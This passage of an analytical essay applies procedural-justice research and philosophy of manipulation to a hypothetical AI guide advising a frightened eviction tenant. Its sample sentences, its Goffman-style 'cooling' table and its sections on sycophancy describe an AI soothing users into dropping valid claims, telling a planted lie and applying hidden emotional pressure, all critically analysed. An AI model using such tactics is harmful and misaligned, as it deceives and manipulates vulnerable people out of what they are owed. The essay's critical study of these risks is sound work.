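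The dispute over whether fair treatment changes behaviour has been strongest in research on policing. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler argued that fair treatment leads people to see the authorities as legitimate, and that people who see them as legitimate are more likely to obey the law. He relied on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. Many surveys since have found that people who report fair treatment also report seeing the authorities as more legitimate and obeying the law more.

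Nagin and Telep accept these associations but see little evidence that fair treatment causes the compliance. Someone who already trusts the police may see an ambiguous encounter as fair, and may also obey the law for other reasons. *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, which assesses three decades of research, also finds convincing evidence that perceived fairness and legitimacy are correlated. But it finds little evidence that making the police fairer substantially improves cooperation, or that fair process affects cooperation more than fair outcomes do.

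Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments in other settings, together with other causal studies, gave reformers enough evidence to act on. Nagin and Telep answer that they object to more than the lack of experiments. They doubt that one or a few polite encounters can shift people's views of the police much, because those views come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences. They also expect little effect on violent crime and theft, because people accept that these are wrong whatever they think of the police. They still want the police to treat people fairly, because fair treatment has social value whether or not it reduces crime.

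A large experiment has since complicated the picture. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 28 officers and 120 crime hot spots in three American cities to intensive training in procedural justice or to standard policing. Telep also co-wrote the sceptical review. The trained officers behaved more fairly in the field and made many fewer arrests. Crime incidents in their hot spots fell by 14% relative to the others, and residents there were less likely to see the police as harassing people or using unnecessary force.

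But Weisburd and colleagues found no significant difference in how procedurally just or legitimate residents thought the police were. This is hard to square with Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment works by making the police seem more legitimate. Perhaps most residents never met the trained officers, so any change in legitimacy was confined to the few who did. Or crime may have fallen for some other reason, such as officers spending their time differently. The trial is good evidence that this training can help, but much weaker evidence about why.

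All of this is hard to apply directly to the tenant. The relevant behaviour in her case is filing her papers, turning up to the hearing and keeping to any agreement she signs. Nagin and Telep's point about violent crime and theft doesn't apply, because people don't generally grow up with strong moral feelings about filing deadlines. Their point about a lifetime of influences probably does apply. If earlier dealings have taught her that courts side with landlords, one courteous chat is unlikely to change her mind.

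### When the result matters more

In *"It Depends on the Outcome"* (2018), Valerie Jenness and Kitty Calavita tested how much fair process matters to prisoners. They drew on interviews with a random sample of men in three California prisons about the grievance system, through which prisoners complain about their treatment. Whether the men had won was by far the most important factor in their judgments of fairness. The researchers attributed this partly to the high stakes of prison life, where a grievance may concern medical care or a release date.

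Jenness and Calavita argued that the importance of procedural justice depends on the institution. Their findings may also differ from earlier research partly because the researchers asked different questions. Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw found in 1985 that the fairness of the outcome explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with that outcome as the fairness of the procedure did. Lind and Tyler concluded that fair procedures improve people's attitudes to institutions and authorities more than their feelings about a particular result. So a prisoner who loses a grievance could be bitter about the loss and still think somewhat better of an officer who listened to him.

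The tenant's situation is more like the prisoners' than the students', because she may lose her home. If she does, we should expect the loss to affect her view of the process more than anything the guide said to her. A guide that treats her courteously but gets the filing deadline wrong has probably failed by her standards.

### Hearings before a machine

Being heard by a machine may not count as being heard. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, with two experiments in which Americans read a short story about a man named John Smith. In the first, which had 1,710 participants, John wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a drugs trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the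 decision was reached. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Ratings were 0.47 points lower on average when an algorithm decided than when a human judge did. A hearing raised them by 0.30 points and an understandable decision by 0.31. The drop for the algorithm was about the same for the camera as for the prison sentence, even though the sentence put ten years of someone's life at stake.

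The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants, and the results were similar. These are the average fairness ratings that follow from the researchers' statistical model:

| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Adding a hearing therefore improved the algorithm's result, but it still fell short of a human judge with no hearing. The gap closed only when the researchers compared an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision with a human who did neither. They call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could be useful where the realistic alternative is a rushed official who never meets the applicant, but it is a low standard for a court.

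A hearing may well help somewhat less before a machine than before a human. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a hearing added 0.47 points before a human and 0.13 before an algorithm. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction, so Chen and colleagues are a little too confident in concluding that a hearing helps as much before a machine as before a human.

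They also looked for reasons why people preferred the human. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John felt he had a good chance to speak accounted for just 2%. If this is right, people distrust robot judges mainly because they expect them to make mistakes. The researchers say the analysis depends on strong assumptions that can't be checked. The participants were also guessing how John felt rather than sitting through their own bail hearings. They took part in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the machine in the story only transcribed John's speech and scored it. A system that replies might make people feel more heard, or it might annoy them more.

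More recent experiments asked people about their own troubles. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Rubin and colleagues found the same effect in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, but people rated those labelled as human more empathic and supportive. The difference came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

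This suggests that an honest guide, which tells the tenant that it is a machine, may do less good by saying "I feel for you" than by showing that it understands her problem. It could show this by correctly connecting the boiler, the missed rent and the date of the landlord's notice. However, these experiments measured how people felt about a reply, and none of the participants had a legal case at stake.

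### What carries over to a guide that decides nothing

Most of this research concerns whoever makes the decision. Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded AI that assists people and studied only the extreme case of a machine that decides alone. People may be more relaxed about a guide. The US National Center for State Courts (2023) discusses evidence that people accept AI more readily for gathering initial information in a case. It suggests that search engines may have made people used to this, but acknowledges that the reason is unclear. This AI helps the court, so the evidence is only loosely relevant to a tenant asking for help on her phone.

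Respect carries over most easily, because a guide can be courteous, use the tenant's own account of events and tell her about her rights without any power over her case. Neutrality needs some adjustment, because a charity's guide may properly take her side against the landlord but should still be even-handed between her two options. The guide can also help the court seem fairer, as understandable decisions did in the robot court experiments, by explaining how judges decide eviction cases and which facts will matter in hers.

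Voice applies only in part to an AI guide, which can at best help a litigant to be heard by the judge. If she has already told her story to a patient listener, a judge who gives her four minutes may seem ruder by comparison. Nobody seems to have measured this risk. She may instead arrive with a clear, short statement and make better use of the four minutes. An experiment could test which effect is stronger by giving some litigants a guide and others a printed leaflet with the same information, then asking both groups after the hearing how fairly the judge had treated them.

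## When does comfort lead people to give up what they are owed?

Long before chatbots, institutions were using kindness to quieten people who had good reason to complain. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, Goffman (1952) based his account of how this works on confidence tricksters. Their victim, the "mark", bets on a game that he thinks the gang has fixed in his favour, and loses everything. The gang leaves with the money, but if the mark seems likely to go to the police, one member stays behind to console him. This "cooler" describes what has happened in a way that helps the mark "accept the inevitable and quietly go home".

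The mark has lost his money and his belief that he was too shrewd to be cheated. The cooler helps him by giving him a new way of seeing himself that he can live with. But the gang provides this comfort to protect itself, because a mark who complains attracts the police and warns off future victims. If he did complain, the police might recover some of his money.

Goffman saw the same process in restaurants, offices, hospitals and failing marriages. Several of the methods he described would be easy to build into an AI guide, deliberately or not:

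| Method | Goffman's example | What a guide might do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitable consoler | A senior manager, or a friend of the mark | Speak with the court's authority, or like a friend |
| Offer a substitute | A failed medical student moves to dentistry | Offer a list of cheap flats in place of help with a defence |
| Let the person vent | A manager listens patiently to a customer | Listen to the whole complaint and file nothing |
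| Stall | The operator hints that the loss may not be real | Say that a case is under review while the appeal deadline passes |
| Save face | An employee resigns to avoid being sacked | Praise a claimant for "choosing to move on" |

Venting is the hardest of these to recognize, because a caring guide should listen too. Goffman's manager listens because he knows that "the full expression of a complaint is likely to weaken it". If a tenant spends an hour telling a guide about her landlord, she may feel that she has made a complaint, so the guide should tell her that nobody has received one.

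### Institutions that gain from silence

Goffman thought that service organizations such as shops and government offices were under strong pressure to pacify people because, unlike a gang of con artists, they can't leave town. Some also save money this way. A benefits office that wrongly stops a payment keeps the money if the claimant doesn't appeal, and an insurer gains when a customer accepts a low offer.

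A guide can end up discouraging claims without anyone at the institution telling it to. Managers might compare two versions, see that one leaves users calmer and produces fewer complaints, and keep that one. Goffman noticed that coolers avoid guilt by deciding that complaints come from bad temper rather than injury. Managers who take a fall in appeals as proof of satisfaction may be fooling themselves in a similar way.

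He also thought that coolers often dislike the work, because most people can't stay indifferent to suffering in front of them. This probably limits how much cooling an institution can get its staff to do. A clerk who has to talk bereaved families out of valid claims may bend the rules, resign or speak to a journalist. With a chatbot, the institution can offer the same patient sympathy to thousands of people without asking any clerk to do it.

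Not everyone cools out. Some people break down, some turn "sour" (they comply but withdraw their goodwill), and some make a formal complaint. Goffman added that groups defending the rights of minorities may encourage a formal complaint because a test case is worth more to them than a pacified victim. So a charity's guide could also have an interest in the tenant's choice, if the charity wants a case to take to a higher court.

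### The two edges of fair treatment

In *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), MacCoun, who taught law and public policy at Berkeley, used Goffman's essay to raise a worry about procedural fairness, calling it a "double-edged sword". People's wish for voice and dignity helps a diverse society cooperate when resources are scarce. But it also lets those who control the resources exploit people, because treating them respectfully often takes fewer resources than giving them a better result.

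He began with an example in which people got a hearing they wanted. In the 1980s New Jersey sent car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, an informal hearing whose result either side could reject. Officials hoped to save court time, but cases took longer, and the share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Surveys suggested this was because litigants on both sides considered telling their story more important than winning or keeping costs down. A guide that comforts the tenant by telling her she can avoid a hearing may therefore be offering to spare her something she wants.

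MacCoun also described a settlement conference that one of his collaborators attended. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse because she wanted a court to hear her. So the judge put on a robe, brought her into a courtroom with no audience and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement.

She might have preferred being heard by the judge to a slightly larger payment, and a trial could have gone badly. But the robe and the witness chair could have led her to think her testimony might affect a ruling, and it matters a great deal whether she understood that the lawyers had already fixed the terms. The request in MacCoun's other anecdote is harder to defend. An insurance executive asked him and a colleague how to make meetings between customers and claims staff more formal, so that fewer customers would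 contest their claims.

Critics had worried about this since at least the 1980s. Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that employers and employees have conflicting interests, so an employer may offer workers a limited say as a "strategic device" for winning their loyalty. In his 1991 essay "Let Them Eat Due Process", Craig Haney complained more broadly that America's preoccupation with fair procedure distracted it from large and lasting inequalities.

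MacCoun took these criticisms seriously but thought they were partly unfair to researchers, many of whom had acknowledged the risk themselves. He also saw that it is awkward for scholars to say that ordinary people misunderstand their own lives, so he proposed comparing people's beliefs about a procedure with how it works. For an AI guide, this could simply mean asking users whether they think anyone at the court has read what they typed, and checking whether anyone has.

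### Do people accept worse offers when they feel fairly treated?

*Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) reports two studies of a decision quite close to the tenant's. The litigants were people and companies in federal injury and contract lawsuits that a court had sent to arbitration. Each could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial.

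Litigants who thought the procedure was fair were much more likely to accept the award. Perceived fairness affected their decision more than the award did, whether the researchers measured the award by its objective size or by the litigants' opinion of it. MacCoun reports standardized associations of 0.47 for perceived fairness and 0.20 for the size of the award, where zero means no association. Companies also relied heavily on fairness, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

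This doesn't prove that anyone accepted a bad award. A litigant who has had a careful hearing may reasonably conclude that the award is about right and that a trial would end similarly. The danger is that a litigant will accept an unfair award because the hearing felt fair. The researchers also didn't assign litigants at random to fair and unfair hearings, so something else, such as a persuasive lawyer, may have affected both the ratings and the decisions.

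Respectful treatment may also stop people from making a claim. MacCoun describes a survey of 996 workers who had lost their jobs. How employers treated them during the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they sued than how much they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal if workers had seen their treatment as honest and respectful. Some of that saving might come from preventing needless lawsuits, and some from workers dropping good claims. The estimate doesn't separate the two, although the difference matters a great deal to the workers.

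Later work by Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos, which MacCoun also reviews, helps explain these results. They argue that people use fair treatment as a substitute for information they don't have. The tenant may not know whether $1,200 is a good offer, so she may judge it partly by how decently everyone behaves. In their experiments, having a voice mattered less when people knew what others had received, or when they learned the result before the procedure. This suggests that an easy precaution is for a guide to give the tenant the figures, and tell her what tenants in similar cases usually get, before it reassures her. The experiments took place in laboratories, and the effect of voice usually shrank rather than disappeared, so this would help only somewhat.

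### When people see through it

A show of listening doesn't always fool people. People who have a say and still get a bad result sometimes feel worse than people who had no say, which the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues called the "frustration effect". Someone who carefully explains her problem to an official who then ignores it has an extra reason to be angry.

This is an important limit on the sceptics' argument, but Lind and Tyler thought the effect was rare, and it depends on people noticing that nobody is listening. In the 1990 experiment on students' work goals, even people who knew their views came too late rated the procedure as fairer than having no say. The experimenters warned that letting people speak would probably work even better for a decision-maker who hid that it changed nothing. The reaction may not help the person much, either. Employees who think a consultation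 is a sham often stop offering their opinions, and an institution that wants fewer complaints might welcome that.

Other people's opinions can affect resentment too. MacCoun cites an experiment by Folger's team in which people's sense of justice depended partly on what others thought of the result. A guide now also offers such opinions, and by calling the landlord's offer "reasonable" or "insulting", it may change how the tenant feels about the offer without giving her any new information.

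### When letting go is the right choice

The tenant may still be right not to fight. MacCoun points out that many psychologists regard accepting a bad situation as a sign of mental health. Research on coping distinguishes trying to change one's circumstances from adjusting to them, and people need to do both. Someone who keeps appealing a decision that no court will reverse may lose years to it, and it would be kind of a friend to help her stop.

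The tenant, however, hasn't lost her home yet. A guide can help her live with owing rent, which she can't change. But she can still decide whether to go to a hearing, so it would be premature to comfort her as if her departure were settled.

With a 40% chance of winning, contesting is the better choice on average only if the home is worth more than $1,650 to her, which means that she would pay at least that much to stay. The threshold depends heavily on her chance of winning. If that chance is *p*, she pays 2,700 − 2,100*p* dollars on average when she contests, which is 1,500 − 2,100*p* more than the $1,200 settlement. Dividing this extra cost by *p* gives the value that the home must exceed:

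| Chance of winning | Average payment if she contests | Contest if the home is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,490 | $12,900 |
| 20% | $2,280 | $5,400 |
| 30% | $2,070 | $2,900 |
| 40% | $1,860 | $1,650 |
| 50% | $1,650 | $900 |
| 60% | $1,440 | $400 |

Suppose two tenants receive the same offer, have the same 40% chance of winning if they contest, and both write that they are terrified. One can move in with her sister and would pay only $500 to stay. The other has a son at the school across the road and would pay $5,000. By their own valuations, contesting leaves the first tenant $460 worse off on average and the second $1,340 better off. The guide can't tell from their messages which tenant is which. If it soothes both of them into settling, it will leave the second tenant worse off on average than if she had contested, and it will be right about the first only by luck.

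The guide therefore has to ask her, for example, where she would go in 14 days and how she would manage a bill for $2,700. If it comforts her instead, it has in effect decided the value of her home for her, and she may never notice that there was a decision to make.

The sum also leaves out some costs, which affect the threshold differently. She has to move if she settles or loses, so winning would save her the cost of moving. If moving costs $1,000, the threshold falls by $1,000. But she bears the costs of a hearing whether she wins or loses, so each dollar of lost wages or childcare raises the threshold by $2.50 (one dollar divided by 40%). With $1,000 in moving costs and $200 in lost wages, she should contest if the home is worth more than $1,150.

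Her fear should be counted too. If she would pay $400 to avoid the strain of a hearing, the threshold rises by $1,000. An accurate description of the hearing might reduce that figure to $100, and the threshold would then rise by only $250. Emotional care can legitimately change her decision in this way, because the hearing has become less distressing for her. But a guide can also steer her by choosing which fear to calm. Settling will look better if it reassures her only about moving, and the hearing will look better if it reassures her only about court, so a fair guide would help with both fears.

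Some things are harder to price. Losing in court might make it harder to rent another flat, and a $2,700 bill could be a disaster for someone with no savings, even if the average looks tolerable. On the other hand, she may value the chance to tell a judge her story, as New Jersey's litigants did. She could also ask the landlord for 30 days instead of 14, an option not included in the sum.

### Encouragement to fight a hopeless case

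Comfort can also do harm by encouraging people to contest cases they will probably lose. Suppose that the tenant has only a 10% chance of winning and values her home at $2,000. Contesting would leave her $1,090 worse off on average. She tells a chatbot how badly the landlord has behaved, and it replies that she has every right to be angry and a strong case. If she then believes that her chance is 60%, she will expect contesting to leave her $960 better off. Her anger may be justified, and hearing so makes it easier for her to believe that her case is strong. Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, known as sycophancy, adds to the risk.

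In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone had no lawyer rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The increase was mostly in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, with none in more complex types.

It isn't clear how much of the rise in filings by people without lawyers is due to AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the data can't prove AI caused it. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes the same point and notes that consumer debt and defaults have also risen. These filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession and ended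 long before ChatGPT.

The case for blaming emotional validation is weaker still. If chatbots were mainly stoking people's grievances, we might expect more complex and bitter disputes as well as more formulaic ones. The pattern in Shah and Levy's data fits a simpler explanation, that AI makes routine documents easy to write. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes, for example, immigrants with long-stalled applications who are using Microsoft Copilot to draft petitions asking a court to make the immigration agency act. These people may well be owed a decision, and previously they had to pay a lawyer or wait.

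The same article describes a 69-year-old man from Minnesota who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after his divorce. That looks more like a case where a friend should have urged caution, but we can't tell from one lawsuit how often chatbots encourage such claims.

Poor success rates don't settle the matter either. According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time in federal district courts between 1998 and 2017. Chatbots can't have caused that, and some of these plaintiffs surely had good claims and lost because they didn't know the procedure. Still, a guide should keep that figure in mind before telling someone she has a strong case.

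The tenant is a defendant, though, and defendants often have the opposite problem. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) reports that 75% of the 20 million civil cases filed in the United States each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Many defendants in eviction and debt cases never turn up, so they lose by default. ABA Journal's *We should focus on—and invest in—AI that serves people without lawyers* says their opponent is usually a landlord, bank, debt collector or government body with a lawyer. Some of these defendants would have had a good defence, and encouragement to attend might have been the most useful thing a guide could offer.

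A guide can encourage someone to turn up without exaggerating her chances. If the tenant's chance is 10%, the guide can tell her so and warn her that she would probably end up owing $2,700. It can also agree that a landlord who ignores a broken boiler has treated her badly, and help her ask him for more time or report the boiler to the city's housing inspectors.

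## When does emotional influence become manipulation?

Feelings are often part of thinking well, even though comfort can lead people to drop good claims or pursue hopeless ones. A cautious deployer might respond to that risk by telling its guide to ignore feelings and stick to the facts, but the guide would then ignore feelings that help people reason. If the tenant contests the eviction, she has a 60% chance of losing and owing $2,700. Some fear is apt, meaning that it fits the danger she faces, and it gives her a reason to read the landlord's papers carefully.

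The guide may also need to adjust her fear. If she thinks the judge can send her to prison for owing rent, an accurate answer should make her less afraid. If her fear fits the facts but is so strong that she can't compare her two options, calming her first helps her decide. If she plans to throw the papers away, the guide should probably frighten her a little by explaining that people who don't turn up usually lose. Cass Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Noggle, who doesn't think it manipulative to make people more afraid of a danger they have underestimated.

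Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, imagines a teenager who bursts into tears because her mother won't come to her school play. If the tears are sincere, her mother learns something she ought to consider, but if the girl is faking them, she is manipulating her mother. The two scenes might look identical, so we can't identify manipulation just by looking for emotional language.

### Rival definitions

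Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) starts from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, nagging and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement). A good definition of manipulation should cover these tactics but not honest argument.

The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason rarely fits ordinary cases. It best fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without thinking. The target of a guilt trip, by contrast, thinks about it a good deal. Broadening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

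Sunstein defines manipulation more flexibly, as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This covers guilt trips and forms designed to confuse people. He admits the definition is a bit too broad, because talking down to people also fails to respect their ability to decide but doesn't necessarily manipulate them. He also offers narrower definitions that treat lies and deception as separate wrongs.

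*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, or "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". This definition fits well when an AI guide's deployer has secretly told it to favour settlements. A tenant using it would think she was getting neutral help, so she would have no reason to be on her guard.

Some manipulation is done openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she cancels out of guilt, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to stay hidden, anyone who noticed it would by definition not have been manipulated. This could encourage telling the public to be more alert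 when the better remedy is to stop the manipulators. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden could reply that an attempt to hide the influence is enough, but that would still exclude Janice's case, because her father doesn't try to hide what he is doing.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argued that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, when someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

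This is probably the most useful definition for emotional care, because it separates calming a baseless fear from calming a well-founded one. But it doesn't easily cover nagging and emotional blackmail. A teenager can nag his parents for a phone without giving them any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Philosophers also disagree about who decides whether a belief or emotion is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, the test depends on whether the influencer regards it as faulty. Janice's father thinks she ought to feel guilty, so by that test he isn't manipulating her. Others, including Sunstein, prefer an objective standard.

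The view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion accounts better for nagging. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 history of informed consent, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms. This view doesn't explain all manipulation, though, because Iago hardly needs any pressure. It may also count too much as manipulation. A landlord who truthfully tells the tenant that his offer expires on Friday pressures her, but that alone doesn't seem manipulative.

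Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) concludes that pressure and trickery both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. On this view, the patient knows that he should refuse the drug, but the doctor's displeasure influences him more than it should.

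This is a neat solution, but it may not cover every case of pressure. Parents who buy the phone to end a month of nagging may correctly judge that peace is worth the price of the phone. If so, they have made no mistake, but their son still seems to have manipulated them. Sunstein also objects that manipulators sometimes prevent mistakes, for example by scaring a friend out of smoking. He accepts that Noggle could answer this by counting faults in how people decide, as well as bad decisions, as mistakes.

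Klenk looks at how the manipulator chose the method. In his account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. His best example is a video site's recommendation system, which offers whatever will keep people watching. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but changed the word to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan carefully.

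But pure comfort doesn't reveal reasons either. A nurse who squeezes a patient's hand is trying to calm him, not show him why he should be calm. Under Klenk's definition, this seems to be manipulation. Klenk can accept that because he doesn't use the word as a criticism. He thinks parents often manipulate small children and are often right to. Sunstein doesn't count cheering people up as manipulation unless it is meant to influence their choices. His view suits AI guides better because it lets a guide comfort the tenant for her own sake but requires more care once the comfort could affect whether she signs.

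Other philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, considers manipulation pervasive but poorly understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that cases of manipulation merely resemble one another to different degrees, and that much manipulation is harmless, such as soothing people's insecurities to make a conversation easier. Barnhill suggests asking about the particular feature that worries us. We could ask whether an influence is hidden, whether it exploits a weakness, or whether the emotion it causes suits the situation. A developer can answer these questions without an agreed definition of manipulation.

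### What does manipulation do to autonomy?

People often object to manipulation because it undermines autonomy, the ability to make decisions based on one's own values and an adequate understanding of the options. Philosophers explain this ability in different ways.

In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed the view that people act autonomously when they endorse their motives on reflection. For a guide, this suggests asking whether the tenant would still stand by her reasons for settling if she knew how she had come to have them. She probably would if an accurate description of the hearing had convinced her that it wasn't worth the strain, but probably not if she had settled because of a line that the deployer picked to increase settlements.

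This test can fail because influence can also shape the reflection. If a guide gradually convinces her that she is bad at standing up for herself, she might wholeheartedly endorse settling because of what the guide led her to believe.

Relational accounts of autonomy deal with this better. In their 2005 essay "Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice", Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth argued that people can run their own lives only if they trust their own feelings and judgement, respect themselves as people with rights, and think what they do has value. These attitudes depend partly on recognition from others. A tenant whose complaints everyone has dismissed for years may know her rights and still not feel entitled to use them.

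Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization. For the tenant, self-determination means having real options, including the hearing and somewhere to go if she loses. Self-governance is the ability to weigh these options and act on her decision, which panic can temporarily take away. Self-authorization means seeing herself as someone whose reasons count, so she feels able to turn the landlord down. Emotional care can support self-governance and self-authorization, which is a good argument against a guide that only gives facts.

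But people who take a relational view may also be tempted to override someone's choice because they think her relationships have damaged her judgement. Petrila made a similar objection about paternalism to therapeutic jurisprudence. If the tenant seems to lack confidence, the guide should make sure she knows she can refuse, and then leave the decision to her.

Sarah Buss has challenged the link between manipulation and autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a reasonable person wouldn't want to ban all manipulation. Her main example is romance, which often involves a lot of it. If the guide misled the tenant, she would still be making her own choice, but the false information would make her less able to get what she wants. That seems to be a loss of autonomy in a fairly ordinary sense.

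Manipulation can also protect a choice that someone has already made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would forgive the friend, though it would have been better to help her another way. This suggests that manipulation is usually wrong but that other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong. A guide will rarely have that excuse with the tenant, because she hasn't decided yet and the guide can tell her the facts.

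Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it breaks the terms of a relationship. A tenant expects her landlord's lawyer to push for a settlement and can discount what he tells her. She doesn't expect this from an AI guide that offers to help her, so the same push from the guide would be worse.

Care ethics starts from people's needs and their dependence on one another. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto argued that good care requires attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. She included competence because kind intentions aren't enough. Responsiveness means finding out how the person receives the care, so an AI guide might ask whether its explanation helped the person or made them more anxious. Tronto also warned that carers can come to think they know people's needs better than the people themselves. Care ethics can't replace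 a definition of manipulation, because someone can be attentive, competent and manipulative at once.

### Four sentences to a frightened tenant

The definitions give different verdicts on things that a guide might well write to the tenant. Suppose that the deployer wants tenants to settle but hasn't told them so. Its staff write "It makes sense to be scared; here is what happens on Tuesday" to introduce an accurate description of the hearing. They choose three other sentences because more tenants settle after reading them:

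- "Most people feel relief once they sign." This is true on the day, but the staff have left out a finding that half of these people regret signing within three months.
- "Judges get annoyed with people who drag this out." This is false, and the staff know it.
- "I would hate to see you go through a hearing."

| Is it manipulative if manipulation is... | "It makes sense to be scared..." | "Most people feel relief..." | "Judges get annoyed..." | "I would hate to see you..." |
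|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No | No | No |
| Failing to respect deliberation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | If it misleads her |
| Non-coercive pressure | No | No | If the court runs the guide | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

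"It makes sense to be scared" passes every test. It treats the tenant's fear as reasonable, and the description that follows gives her information she can reason with. But on Klenk's account, whether the sentence is manipulative depends on why the staff chose it. If they had kept it only because it made tenants use the app for longer, it would be manipulative, even though each tenant would get the same accurate help. That would justify investigating the deployer, but not deleting the sentence.

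The sentence about relief doesn't bypass reason, because the tenant can think about it, and it doesn't pressure her, because she faces no added penalty for refusing the offer. It is manipulative under the other definitions because of what it leaves out. She will probably take it to mean that people are glad they settled, and she has no easy way to learn about the missing finding.

Sunstein thinks that telling people truthfully what most others do usually respects their deliberation. But he objects to a doctor who tells a patient that a drug will halve his risk of a stroke when the risk would only fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The doctor's words are true, but he has chosen them to make a small benefit sound large. The sentence about relief has the same fault, and the guide could correct it by adding that half of these people later regret signing.

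"Judges get annoyed" is a lie, but it doesn't bypass reason in the strict sense, because the tenant may reason well from what the guide has told her. This seems a decisive objection to using the strict definition as a safety test. Sunstein's narrower definitions would also not count the sentence as manipulation, but only because they classify it as a lie, which doesn't excuse it.

Whether a false warning that a judge will be annoyed counts as pressure depends on who deploys the AI system. From a charity's guide, the warning isn't a threat, because the guide can't make the judge annoyed. From the court's own chatbot, the same words might sound like a threat from the court.

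The lie could easily change her decision. If keeping her home is worth $2,000 to her, contesting leaves her $140 better off on average (40% of $2,000, less the extra $660 she expects to pay). Suppose the lie also makes her dread an angry judge, and she would pay $400 to avoid that dread. Settling then looks better by $260. Her dread is a real harm, but it rests on a false belief and would go away if she knew the truth.

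"I would hate to see you go through a hearing" causes the most disagreement. It pressures the tenant because contesting now means disappointing someone, as with the patient and the disapproving doctor. Its influence is partly hidden, because she can see that the guide is appealing to her feelings but not that the staff chose the words to produce settlements. It tricks her if it leads her to believe in a feeling that doesn't exist or makes the hearing seem worse than it is. It induces a mistake, in Noggle's sense, if she thinks she should contest but signs to avoid letting the guide down.

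Sunstein thinks a similar line, "I will be just devastated if you do not go to my birthday party", may well be manipulative even if it involves no trick. This seems to conflict with a footnote in which he denies that pressure is a form of manipulation. He would presumably answer that the line fails to respect the guest's ability to decide. But a guest who cares about her friend might reasonably want to know how he feels.

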